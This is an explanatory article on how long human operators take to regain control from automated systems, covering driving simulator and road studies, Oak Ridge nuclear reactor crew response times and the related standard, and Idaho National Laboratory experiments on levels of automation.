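# Operator takeover time in automated systems: research in US energy laboratories and the military

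## Takeover time and how it is measured

Takeover time is the time a person needs to regain control of a system that has been running itself, such as a reactor, an aircraft, a missile battery or a car on a motorway. In each case a machine does the routine work while a person monitors and directs it, which engineers call supervisory control. The designers rely on that person to handle situations the machine cannot. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on how quickly the person acts and how much time is available.

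Researchers in US energy laboratories and in the military have studied takeover time since the late 1970s, but the best measurements come from automated driving, where anyone with a driving licence is already a qualified operator. Driving is very different from operating a reactor, so the measured times do not carry over directly, but researchers can use the same methods to measure takeover time in other systems.

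### Starting and stopping the clock

Takeover time runs from the takeover request, a signal from the automation that the person must take control, to the person's first deliberate control input. In a car, the request is usually a chime or spoken message, often with a symbol on the dashboard. If the automation fails without a signal, takeover time starts at the failure.

Researchers need a threshold to decide when an input is deliberate. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles on driving, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Other researchers end the measurement earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button to switch the automation off. Takeover times from two studies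 can therefore measure different things. Reactor researchers use a related but stricter measure, operator response time, which runs until the first *correct* manual action.

The time budget is the time between the takeover request, or the first sign of trouble, and the moment when it is too late to act. For a car heading towards a stopped lorry, the budget is the time until the car would hit it at its present speed. A car at 120 km/h covers 233 metres in seven seconds, so a seven-second budget requires sensors that can recognise the lorry from that distance.

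An operator has to notice, understand, decide and act between the takeover request and the control input. A driver reading a newspaper hears the chime and looks up (noticing), sees that a stationary vehicle blocks the lane (understanding), checks the mirror and chooses between braking and changing lanes (deciding), then turns the wheel (acting). Researchers can time some of these steps separately. Eye trackers record when the driver first glances at the road, and sensors detect when the driver's hands return to the wheel.

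The steps overlap, however, so a driver can make a first input well before regaining good control. Drivers can have their hands on the wheel while they are still searching the road. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to position their hands and feet hardly varied between situations, perhaps because the movement, unlike understanding the situation, is largely a reflex. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with a five-second time budget made their first input after 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds after 2.89. The five-second group drove worse, braking more and checking their blind spots less.

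Drivers need even longer to steady the vehicle. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014) had drivers in a simulator resume control either at regular intervals or after they had looked away from the road for some time. In both conditions, the drivers took roughly 35 to 40 seconds to settle their position in the lane. A driver can therefore take over in two or three seconds and still steer poorly for half a minute.

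### Why people fall out of the loop

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the problem in her short 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but leave the operator the hard tasks they could not work out how to automate. Meanwhile, the operator loses the practice needed to manage those tasks. Bainbridge, who had studied industrial control rooms, observed that a skilled operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, whereas an unpractised one overshoots and corrects. A skilled operator who spends long enough monitoring loses this skill.

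Bainbridge also described how operators lose track of a plant's current state much faster than they lose skill. An operator who controls a plant by hand knows what it has been doing, which way it is drifting and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that operators would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to build up this picture, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do so. Her paper contains no takeover times, but it explains why they should be long.

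Human factors researchers call the combined effect the out-of-the-loop problem. People lose awareness and skill while automation does the work, and are then slower or worse at manual control. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995, in an experiment that became a model for much later work. Participants chose routes in a simulated car navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. Endsley and Kiris varied the level of automation, which is how much of the task the machine did.

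| Level of control | What the expert system did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Decided and acted |
| Decision support | Recommended a choice | Decided and acted |
| Consensual | Decided, and acted after approval | Approved or refused |
| Monitored | Decided and acted unless stopped | Could veto |
| Full automation | Decided and acted | Watched |

After the expert system failed, everyone had to make the remaining decisions unaided. People who had worked with automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually throughout. Full automation impaired performance more than the intermediate levels did.

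Endsley and Kiris also questioned the participants to test their situation awareness, or how well they knew what the system was doing, what that meant and what would happen next. People under full automation could report the raw facts about as well as the manual group but were worse at knowing what the facts meant. This counts against the simplest explanation, that people with nothing to do stop looking at the screen. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to a shift from active to passive processing, in which a person who only watches takes in the data without working anything out from them. The experiment was too brief to test Bainbridge's other claim, about skills that decay over months.

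Endsley and David Kaber then studied which parts of a task a designer can safely automate. Their 1999 experiment used a ten-level scale that divided the work into monitoring, generating options, choosing among them and carrying out the choice. Automating the last part improved performance most while everything worked, but it made recovery worse when the automation failed. Kaber, Onal and Endsley found a similar trade-off in 2000 with a simulated remote-controlled robot for handling nuclear materials. The design that performs best in normal operation may be a poor one to take over from, and designers who test only normal operation will not discover this.

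One response is to let the level of automation vary during the work. In adaptable automation, the operator sets the machine's share of the task. In adaptive automation, the machine changes its own share in response to conditions or signs of the operator's state, such as workload. The difference matters for takeover time because operators who choose to take back a task know the change is coming and usually know why, while an adaptive system can hand work to someone who did not expect it. Each such shift may therefore be a takeover itself.

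### How long drivers take

Most driving experiments have put people in emergencies, but Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton studied ordinary handovers, such as the one before a motorway exit. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), they tested 26 drivers in a simulator, once while the drivers monitored the automation and once while they read a newspaper. The car travelled at 70 mph, and a request to take or give up control arrived every 30 to 45 seconds. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary in Claims Journal, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. Reading made them slower on the whole and their times more variable.

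A follow-up study, *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017), compared the monitoring drives in the simulator with drives by twelve people using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on English motorways. In the simulator, the median takeover time was 4.56 seconds and the longest was 25.75 seconds. Those drivers had no newspaper, so distraction by a side task cannot explain the slowest takeover. On the road, the median was 3.08 seconds and the longest was 15.41 seconds.

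The method lengthened some of these times and shortened others. The experimenters told drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe, so some of the long times reflect caution rather than an inability to take over sooner. Drivers in the simulator ended the automation with a button on a central touchscreen, while the Tesla drivers could use the brake, the steering wheel or a stalk beside it. Reaching for the screen may account for part of the gap. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra training for insurance purposes and had a safety driver next to them. However, everyone expected a request within the minute, which would have shortened their times compared with those of real drivers after an hour of automated motorway driving.

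The widest collection of results is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, who belonged to an EU training network on automated driving. It pools 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. Liang and colleagues compared its results with 1,143 takeovers in real cars reported by four manufacturers.

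| Source of the times | Typical takeover time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, non-critical (Eriksson and colleagues) | median 4.56 s | 1.97–25.75 s, single handovers |
| Motorway, non-critical (Eriksson and colleagues) | median 3.08 s | 1.21–15.41 s, single handovers |
| 129 studies (Zhang and colleagues) | average mean 2.72 s | 0.69–19.79 s, means of test conditions |
| Real cars, four manufacturers (Liang and colleagues) | average mean 1.14 s | 0.83–3.10 s, means of manufacturers |

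Much of this disagreement comes from the time budget. Within the same experiment, drivers with a long budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average than drivers with a short one. People who had to brake for a sudden red stop sign did so in 0.87 seconds, while people who saw a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues explain this with an older distinction between ability and motivation. Drivers who have time use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. Reports therefore have to give the time budget with every takeover time, because relaxed tests don't measure the fastest a person could take over and emergencies don't measure the time a person needs for a calm handover.

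Other influences are easier to interpret:

- Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds. A visual task on a fixed screen added only 0.29, so much of the cost lies in putting the thing down and moving the arms.
- Drivers were a full second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Since most experiments test each person several times, published averages flatter the driver who meets the situation once in a year.
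- Closed eyes cost 1.19 seconds, though few studies have tested this.
- Traffic slows people down. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no side task took 2.58 seconds on an empty road and 3.52 in dense traffic.
- Age had no consistent effect. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may also choose to respond sooner, or involve themselves less in the side task.

Liang and colleagues count 23 such determinants and sort them into those that make the task harder and those that make the driver less capable. They warn that the determinants interact, so adding the separate delays from fatigue, phone use and heavy rain would not give a reliable takeover time for a driver facing all three.

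Takeover time depends partly on whether the automation announces its failure. Without an announcement, the driver has to detect from the behaviour of the car, or from the road, that something is wrong. In direct comparisons, a request to take over shortened takeover time by 0.58 seconds on average, and a sound or vibration shortened it by 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual signal. The benefit of a request is probably larger than measured, because drivers who never notice a silent failure have no takeover time and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, drop out of the reported averages. About 93% of the averages they collected come from tests with a request, so the literature mostly covers the easier case of announced failures.

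On the scale set by the engineering body SAE International, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. From Level 3, the driver may look away until the system issues a takeover request. Google reported in 2015 that its professional test drivers, whose job was to watch, responded to failures in 0.84 seconds on average over 272 events. This is a fair measure of how quickly a trained and attentive person responds, but it would be a poor basis for designing a car marketed as not needing anyone's attention.

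### Why the spread matters more than the mean

Most takeover times are short, but a few are much longer. Nobody can respond in less than about half a second, but there is almost no upper limit. Eriksson and colleagues treat their times as log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve.

Such a curve is defined by its median, *m*, and the standard deviation of the logarithms, σ. In the simulator drives, the median was 4.56 seconds and the middle half of the times spanned 1.63 seconds. Solving 2*m* · sinh(0.674σ) = 1.63 gives a σ of about 0.26. The rows below assume that a designer allows seven seconds, a limit many driving studies have used. The first row describes the fitted curve. In the second, everyone is 10% faster, and in the third, the median is unchanged but σ doubles.

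| Distribution | Median | Mean | Share slower than 7 s | Time that covers 99 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the simulator drives | 4.56 s | 4.7 s | 5% | 8.4 s |
| Everybody 10% faster | 4.10 s | 4.2 s | 2% | 7.6 s |
| Same median, σ doubled | 4.56 s | 5.2 s | 21% | 15.5 s |

Mean takeover time rises by only half a second between the first row and the third, but the share of drivers who miss the budget rises from one in twenty to one in five. A designer who looked only at the means would overlook this fourfold increase in risk.

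Even the fitted curve underestimates how often very long takeover times occur. It puts the odds of a 25.75-second takeover at far less than one in a billion, yet one occurred among roughly 300 requests. A curve that fits the middle of the data can fit the tail badly, probably because the slowest cases have different causes, such as a driver waiting for a gap in the traffic or missing the message altogether. More data on typical drivers would not help much with that. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that collisions depend on outliers, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and they decline to derive a safe time budget from their averages. They do find that the mean and the standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so a high mean is some warning of a wide spread, but it does not show how long the slowest people will take.

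In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton concluded that designers should use the range of takeover times, not only the average. He and Eriksson also warned against applying the seven seconds from emergency research to ordinary handovers, because a hurried driver may swerve or brake hard when there is nothing to avoid.

How much longer the budget should be is less clear than it appears in the literature. Liang and colleagues propose adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. They calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from ten earlier experiments. The experimenters recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, but in eight of the eleven experiments in the review's table, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tried. Those experiments show that four or five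 seconds is too short, but not when extra time stops helping. Liang and colleagues expect the benefit to end because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm, but they offer their curve of this relationship as a hypothesis for others to test.

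## Oak Ridge's reactor operator response times and the rule for crediting human action

When a pump fails or a pipe breaks in a nuclear plant, some protective actions have to follow within seconds, so the plant takes them automatically. Others can wait for several minutes, and designers can leave these to the control room operators instead of building and maintaining another automatic system. When the plant's safety analysis relies on operators to take an action, engineers call it a credited operator action. The analysis holds only if the operators act within the time allowed, and in the 1970s US designers had almost no measurements of how long operators take to act.

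### The ten-minute rule

Designers and regulators often used a "ten-minute rule", under which the safety analysis could not rely on an operator during the first ten minutes of an accident but could afterwards. Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, found no written statement of the rule and no basis for the number. Designers frequently used other margins.

In 1973 the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, began drafting a standard, N660, to replace case-by-case argument. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, voted against the first draft in 1974 because it wanted more automation and much longer margins, such as an hour. A 1976 trial version allowed 10 minutes for fairly common events and 20 minutes for rarer ones, but the writing group acknowledged that it had no data to justify these values. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by then the regulator,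 asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to find some. Oak Ridge belongs to the Department of Energy, but the NRC paid for the work, which began in 1978 as the Safety-Related Operator Actions programme.

Bott and Haas began with a six-month search of the NRC's files and the records of five plant sites for accidents and near-accidents in which operators had to act. Few entries gave usable times. Operators wrote up their logs after things had calmed down, and in one case two documents gave times eight minutes apart for the opening of the same valve.

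The best evidence came from false starts of the emergency cooling pumps, after which an operator has to find the cause and stop the pumps. In the 44 cases with recorded times, the median was 1.7 minutes, and one case in ten took more than 6 minutes. Bott and Haas also surveyed operators, who estimated the median at 18 seconds. For a relief valve stuck open, operators estimated 21 seconds, while the few plant records gave an average of 5.1 minutes. Safety analysts of the period relied heavily on expert opinion because they had nothing better, so a gap this large was a good reason to measure response times.

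In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they wrongly believed the reactor had too much. The action plan that followed added reasons for the research. According to NRC's *Long-Term Training Simulator Upgrade*, the plan called for data on operator performance and guidance on what operators should do in accidents, and it named safety-related operator action as a research item. The N660 draft dealt only with whether operators had time to take the right action, so it did not address errors like the one at Three Mile Island, where operators acted within minutes but took the wrong action.

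### How the standard divides the time

N660 later became ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its central idea is to give the operator separate time allowances for working out what has happened and for responding. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) describe the 1981 draft's version of this idea in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*.

The designer first works out how long after the start of the event the plant would exceed a design limit. The designer then subtracts the wait for the first alarm and the time that pumps and valves need to take effect after someone switches them on. The remainder is the time available to the operator, and it has to cover two allowances.

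- The diagnosis allowance, which the draft calls Time Test 1, gives the crew time to get over the initial shock, check that the automatic systems have worked, identify the event and plan a response. It is 5 minutes for events of moderate frequency (Condition II), 10 minutes for infrequent ones (Condition III) and 20 minutes for the rarest and most severe accidents (Condition IV).
- The action allowance, Time Test 2, gives at least 45 seconds for each switch or control, including a check that the equipment has responded. If the actions come later, as a separate sequence, the designer adds a fixed period for noticing and planning, which is one minute for a Condition II event.

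Suppose a Condition III event would take a plant past a design limit in 16 minutes unless the operator works four switches. The delays in this example are invented, but the allowances come from the 1981 draft.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Start of the event to the design limit | 16 |
| Less the wait for the first alarm | 0.5 |
| Less the delay in pumps and valves | 2 |
| **Time available to the operator** | **13.5** |
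| Diagnosis, Condition III | 10 |
| Four switches at 45 seconds each | 3 |
| **Time the draft requires** | **13** |

The designer may credit the operator, with half a minute to spare. If the same event were in Condition II, the draft would require only 8 minutes, but in Condition IV it would require 23, and the designer would have to automate the action. The category therefore matters far more than the number of switches and can determine whether a plant needs another automatic system.

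The writing group gave rare, severe events more time because it expected them to frighten operators more and to be less familiar to them. Beare and colleagues pointed out that familiarity depends on training as well as on how often an event happens. Every operator had practised for a large pipe break, although none had seen one in a working plant.

They also doubted the draft's assumption that a crew diagnoses the problem before acting. Operators memorise the immediate actions for many alarms and often take them before they know the cause. They may then use the plant's response to work out what is wrong. For events like these, there may be no clear boundary between the time allowances for diagnosis and action.

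### What the crews did in the simulator

Because plant records were thin, Oak Ridge and its contractor, General Physics Corporation, turned to the full-size replica control rooms that utilities used for training. They began with replicas of control rooms for pressurised-water reactors, in which high pressure keeps the core's cooling water liquid. Bott, Haas and colleagues (1981) ran seven events with ten teams, and Crowe, Beare and colleagues (1983) ran 14 exercises with 24 teams of licensed operators from one utility.

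The study by Beare and colleagues covered boiling-water reactors, in which the cooling water turns to steam inside the reactor. They took 24 teams of four or five people from three utilities through ten simulated events during refresher training. The simulator's computer checked every switch four times a second. Response time generally ran from the first alarm until any team member took a significant action specific to the event. For two events, the feedwater control failure and the loss of condenser vacuum, it ran from the fault itself.

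| Event | Condition | Typical time | 95th percentile | Diagnosis allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater control failure | II | 12 s | 69 s | 300 s |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | II | 7 s | 57 s | 300 s |
| Feedwater pump trip | II | 10 s | 55 s | 300 s |
| Turbine trip | II | 17 s | 54 s | 300 s |
| Condenser tube leak | II | 75 s | 322 s | 300 s |
| Radioactivity in cooling water | II | 112 s | 297 s | 300 s |
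| Loss of condenser vacuum | II | 185 s | 387 s | 300 s |
| Loss of off-site power | III | 12 s | 55 s | 600 s |
| Relief valve stuck open | III | 89 s | 350 s | 600 s |
| Fuel damage | IV | 7 s | 22 s | 1,200 s |

The typical time is the geometric mean, which equals the median if the times are log-normal, as they roughly were. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of teams should respond, and the writing group wanted designers to use it. (The figure for loss of off-site power may be a slip. It matches the one for the feedwater pump trip, and no team in the study took longer than 32 seconds.)

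Eight of the ten 95th percentiles fall within the draft's diagnosis allowance. The tube leak exceeds it by 22 seconds and loss of vacuum by 87. But timing for loss of vacuum started at the fault, and the only early sign was a slow fall in the plant's electrical output reading.

But the times do not follow the categories. Crews responded fastest to the Condition IV event, for which the draft allows four times as long as for a loss of vacuum. Beare and colleagues attributed the differences to what the crews had to do. Fuel damage and a feedwater pump trip set off specific alarms, and the right response is simple and well practised. A stuck relief valve takes longer because someone has to leave the main control board and read a temperature recorder on a back panel to find out which valve is stuck, so a better display could shorten the response.

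The study included only three events from Conditions III and IV, too few to determine whether severity affects response time. It also could not test the effect of fear, because everyone knew the reactor was a simulation. The results do show that a designer cannot predict response time from the category alone.

Several features of the set-up made the crews look quick. The teams were larger than the usual two or three operators per reactor, and timing stopped when any member first acted. Beare and colleagues calculated that a team of four has about a 94% chance of including at least one person faster than average. The crews also expected trouble, and eight teams reacted to the feedwater control failure before its alarm sounded.

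A quick first action did not guarantee a complete response. Of 614 switch operations that the written procedures specifically required, the teams left out 33, or 5.4%. The standard handbook on human error at the time put the chance of skipping an item in a procedure at about 0.3%. Many of the omitted operations were minor housekeeping, and a crew that missed one step with four switches scored four errors, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, a gap this large suggests that error rates from calm work may be too low for emergencies.

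There was no simple trade-off between speed and accuracy. Five of the six fastest teams omitted nothing, but the events that drew the fastest responses tended to have more omissions, perhaps because the crews worked from memory without opening the procedure. Neither pattern was statistically firm. Teams with more total experience in power plants were somewhat faster, and both slow responses and omissions were more common in teams that felt they had too little hands-on practice.

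*Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) reviews the whole programme, including 34 pressurised-water crews. It reports broadly the same results for both kinds of reactor: log-normal response times, omissions of about 5% and no apparent link between response time and severity.

### Calibrating the simulator against real plants

Oak Ridge had planned from the start to check the simulator times against real events. If the two differed by a fairly constant factor, researchers could run hundreds of simulated accidents and convert the results. Memphis State University collected operator response times from plant records, and Beare, Dorris and colleagues (1983), in *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions*, compared them with operator response times in the simulator for similar events.

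According to Krois and Haas, experienced boiling-water crews responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than crews had in real plants, and their times varied less. Relatively inexperienced pressurised-water crews were at first as slow in the simulator as in the field, or slower. In a later analysis, limited to the plant that the simulator copied, the two sets of times were closer. There was therefore no single factor for converting simulator times to field times, and Krois and Haas called the findings suggestive but not conclusive.

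Multiplying the simulator's 95th-percentile response times by the boiling-water factor of six puts all seven Condition II events over their five-minute allowance and the stuck relief valve over its ten-minute allowance. This correction raises the number of events that fail the draft standard from two to eight out of ten.

That calculation is crude. Operators usually rounded logged times to the nearest minute, which badly distorts a ten-second response, and they often wrote the times down from memory. The data on the stuck relief valve also suggest a smaller factor. The early plant records average 5.1 minutes, about three and a half times the typical simulator time. The ratio is smaller still if the simulator time includes the 40 seconds or so before the alarm. But real crews have reasons to be slower. They are not waiting for something to break, the first signs may be ambiguous, and shutting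 down a working reactor by mistake is costly. Designers would take a considerable risk if they applied the raw simulator times to a real plant.

### Predicting a distribution of times

No laboratory could test enough crews on every possible accident, so the programme ended with a computer model that predicts response times from a description of the task. Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues (1984) called it the Operator Personnel Performance Simulation in *Safety-Related Operator Actions*.

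An analyst first breaks a response into steps and answers a questionnaire about the scenario, including conditions likely to affect performance. The model arranges the steps as a network with four parts: detecting the disturbance, processing the information, operating the equipment and recovering from errors. Simulator experiments supplied time distributions and error probabilities, and the task analyses supplied the order of the steps and much of their timing. The model produces a probability distribution of the time to complete the whole action correctly, which is more useful than the time to the first switch movement. The designer can use this distribution to find how often the crew would finish too late.

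In the simplest version of such a model, an operator might take 20 seconds to notice an alarm, 60 to choose a procedure and 45 to work a switch, for 125 seconds in all. If the operator sometimes works the wrong switch and needs two minutes to discover and correct it, most responses still take about 125 seconds but a few take more than four minutes. (These numbers are invented to show the principle.)

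The Oak Ridge model represented the plant as a simple delay before it exceeded its safety limits. It assumed that operators mostly follow rules and habits, because modelling how someone reasons through an unfamiliar fault was beyond the project. Kozinsky and colleagues compared its predictions with plant records for a failed relief valve and found general agreement, but they asked for more extensive tests. The agreement is weak support for a general model because it covers only one event, for which operators already had a procedure. Krois and Haas described the model as an initial effort.

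By then, Kozinsky and colleagues had turned against using time as the only criterion for reliability, and they called the N660 approach inadequate for doing so. Operators can fail even when they have enough time, although too little time makes failure certain.

The next NRC experiments reflected this change. Researchers scored 16 boiling-water and 20 pressurised-water crews on whether they began each task, how much of it they did correctly and how long it took. A crew that touched the right switch quickly but then lost control of the water level would have scored well on the earlier measure. In the pressurised-water study, researchers also measured how long the reactor's temperature margin and water levels stayed outside their limits. Krois and Haas reported no significant difference in overall performance between crews with more and less experienced supervisors.

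### From available time to a probability of failure

A pass-or-fail allowance is of limited use to a risk analyst, who needs the probability that a crew will not respond in time. In 1984 Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic proposed a formula for it, the Human Cognitive Reliability curve, in work for the Electric Power Research Institute, the US utilities' research body. If *t* is the time available and *T* is the median response time, the probability of no response is

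*P* = exp{−[(*t*/*T* − *B*) / *A*]^*C*}

as long as *t*/*T* is greater than *B*. Below that point *P* is 1, because nobody has had time to respond. The constants depend on the kind of thinking involved, following a scheme by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based actions are practised to the point of habit, rule-based actions follow a procedure, and knowledge-based actions require the operator to reason from an understanding of the plant.

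| Type of action | *A* | *B* | *C* | No response after 3 × median | Time for 95% to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.03% | 1.7 × median |
| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3% | 2.6 × median |
| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8% | 3.6 × median |

If crews typically need one minute to respond and have three available, the chance of no response in that time is about 3 in 10,000 for a habitual action and 3 in 100 for one that follows a procedure. An analyst who misjudges the type of action can therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The curve also rests on the assumptions that response times for all actions of one type have the same spread once divided by their median, and that this spread is narrowest for habitual actions.

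The Oak Ridge times fit this poorly. A feedwater pump trip has a clear alarm and a practised response, so response times should be tightly bunched. But the 95th percentile was 5.4 times the typical time, a wider spread than the curve allows even for knowledge-based actions. Two of the 23 teams took more than three times the typical time. For the much slower response to radioactivity in the cooling water, the 95th percentile was only 2.6 times the typical time. One explanation is that a 30-second distraction triples a 15-second response but lengthens a three-minute response by only a sixth.

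The institute later tested the curve on crews in plant simulators, in its Operator Reliability Experiments. The results, which Spurgin and colleagues published in 1990, did not support using the categories of skill, rule and knowledge to predict the spread of response times. The institute replaced the formula with a log-normal curve whose median and spread come from simulator data or estimates for each kind of response. This is the same type of distribution Oak Ridge had found, but an analyst still needs a believable estimate of the slow tail. An Idaho National Laboratory review, *Simulation and Non Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches*, described the treatment of timing as a critical gap between existing methods and the needs of simulation-based analysis.

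### What regulators adopted

The American Nuclear Society published the finished standard as ANSI/ANS-58.8 in 1984 and revised it in 1994 and 2019. The standard kept the separate allowances for diagnosis and action, despite the Oak Ridge researchers' objections to using time as the sole test.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects, in its *Safety Assessment Principles*, that automatic systems will deal with faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, with no need for human action in that time. The plant in the worked example above reaches its limit after 16 minutes, so a British designer would normally have to automate the response however few switches it involved. Using a single figure avoids the doubtful link between severity and response time but requires more automatic equipment. The figure is also less excessive than the raw simulator times suggest, because the four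 slowest 95th percentiles in the boiling-water study come to between 30 and 39 minutes when multiplied by six.

Under Generic Issue B-17, the NRC had sought to set a time criterion for safety-related operator actions and decide when automation should be compulsory. It eventually closed the issue without new requirements. Plants could use ANSI/ANS-58.8 to support a proposal, but the NRC continued to judge credited actions case by case.

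In a 1997 information notice, the NRC warned plant owners that they might need its approval before replacing an automatic action with a manual one or changing the time allowed for an operator to act. Its reviewers looked at the procedures and training, the route an operator would have to walk, the information available in the control room and the chance of recovering from a plausible mistake. In later reviews they also compared the time available with the time a crew had been shown to need. Some designers of newer reactors hope to avoid the question of whether to credit operator action by designing plants that need no prompt human action.

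## Idaho's experiments on regaining control after automation fails

Oak Ridge timed crews at reactors where operators still do much of the control work themselves. Designers of small modular reactors, which a utility would install in groups and run with fewer staff, expect automation to take over more of that work. Operators would then spend most of their time watching and would step in mainly when the automation failed.

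In 2014 and 2015, the Human-Automation Collaboration project at Idaho National Laboratory ran two experiments on how operators regain control after automation fails. The Department of Energy's Advanced Reactor Technologies programme funded the project. Earlier laboratory experiments had led many researchers to recommend an intermediate level of automation, as a compromise between good routine performance and good recovery from failures. The Idaho researchers hoped that adaptable automation, in which the operator decides how much to hand over, would make the compromise unnecessary. Few studies had compared adaptable automation with an intermediate level, because most compared only manual and fully automatic control.

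### A chemical plant in place of a reactor

Most advanced reactors were too early in their design for anyone to have built a full simulator, and trained operators were hard to recruit. The researchers therefore wrote a simulation of a chemical plant that a psychology student could learn to run. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes a plant that supplies an invented chemical to two customers, who each want a certain concentration at a certain rate. The two products and their changing demand mimic a small reactor that supplies both electricity and industrial heat and adjusts its output to the grid.

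Water flows from a heater tank to a storage tank and then into two mixing tanks, where pumps add the chemical. The operator has to keep seven quantities within limits: the levels of all four tanks, the temperature of the heater tank and the concentrations in the two mixing tanks. Some of these affect each other. Adding feed water raises the level in the heater tank but also cools the tank, so the operator has to switch on the heating coil too. An alarm lights up on the display when a quantity goes outside its limits.

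People could run the plant at four levels of automation:

- **Manual.** The operator sets every valve, pump and heater.
- **Intermediate.** When a quantity starts to drift, the software proposes a remedy and estimates how long remains. The operator can approve it, dismiss it or do something else.
- **Adaptable.** The operator can hand any of four parts of the plant to the software and take them back. The software can run a later part only if it also runs the parts that feed it.
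- **Automatic.** The software runs everything. The operator watches and can switch any pump or valve back to manual.

### The 2014 experiment

The first participants were 101 psychology students at Idaho State University, who each spent about an hour on the experiment. *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015) reports that each student used one level of automation in two scenarios. In one of them, a pump failed to start when its valve opened, and the student had to run it by hand.

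The researchers expected adaptable automation to give the best combination of performance and situation awareness, but it did no better than the intermediate level. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because many students lost control of the plant and never regained it, which added noise to the results. Students at both levels also delegated about the same number of actions to the software, so the two levels differed less in practice than intended.

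### The 2015 experiment

For the second experiment, the researchers made the simulated plant easier to stabilise and recruited 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. Each participant spent about ten hours on the experiment. Everyone trained for a day and had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. A shutdown occurred when a quantity went far outside its limits, after which the simulation reset itself and the participant carried on.

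Each participant then returned for four sessions and ran the plant for 20 minutes at each level in every session. Because everyone used all four levels, differences in skill between people could not explain differences between levels.

Each run included two routine changes and two faults. In a routine change, a customer asked for a new concentration or flow rate, and the operator had about a minute to adjust before production resumed. The faults affected the pumps that fed the mixing tanks. Either the automation failed and the operator had to override it, or there was a silent failure, in which a pump's flow began to fall with no message or takeover request. The simulation started a fault only when all seven quantities were within their limits.

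Le Blanc and colleagues measured time out of range, the number of seconds in each minute when at least one quantity was outside its limits.

| Level | Minute before a change | Minute of the change | Minute after a change | Minute after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 s | 10.6 s | 8.0 s | 5.8 s |
| Intermediate | 1.8 s | 8.1 s | 6.7 s | 7.0 s |
| Adaptable | 0.8 s | 6.4 s | 2.2 s | 11.9 s |
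| Automatic | 0.2 s | 4.3 s | 1.0 s | 16.7 s |

More automation improved control in routine operation but worsened it after a fault. Under manual control, people spent about as long out of range in an ordinary minute as in the minute after a fault. This comparison slightly understates the effect of a fault, because faults began only when the plant was operating normally. Under full automation, time out of range rose from almost zero in an ordinary minute to more than 15 seconds in the minute after a fault.

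Adaptable automation came close to full automation in routine operation, but people recovered from faults less well with it than at the intermediate level. Le Blanc and colleagues concluded that it had fulfilled half its promise. They do not report how much of the plant people handed over to the automation. If most people delegated nearly all of it, they faced the pump failure in almost the same position as under full automation. The intermediate level's prompts may also have helped by warning people that a quantity was drifting before the alarm lit up, an advantage unrelated to keeping them involved.

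The table does not show that manual control is better overall. In the experiment, ten minutes of running contained one routine change and one fault on average. If the other seven minutes resembled the minute before a change, the plant would be out of range for about 66 seconds under manual control, 34 at the intermediate level, 26 with adaptable automation and 23 with full automation. Full automation has the lowest total even with a fault every ten minutes, a rate no real plant would tolerate. The case against full automation therefore depends on how serious the failures are.

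Safety shutdowns are the best available measure of that. Le Blanc and colleagues report the number of shutdowns around routine changes and the rate of shutdowns after faults. The approximate counts below are derived from those figures.

| Level | Shutdowns around changes | Shutdowns after faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 9 | about 8 | 17 |
| Intermediate | 3 | about 8 | 11 |
| Adaptable | 4 | about 14 | 18 |
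| Automatic | 1 | about 17 | 18 |

Participants had the fewest shutdowns at the intermediate level of automation, and about as many under manual control as under full automation. However, one participant had 23 shutdowns in 29 faults, about half of the shutdowns after faults. Le Blanc and colleagues do not say at which levels these occurred, so this one person could account for much of the difference between levels.

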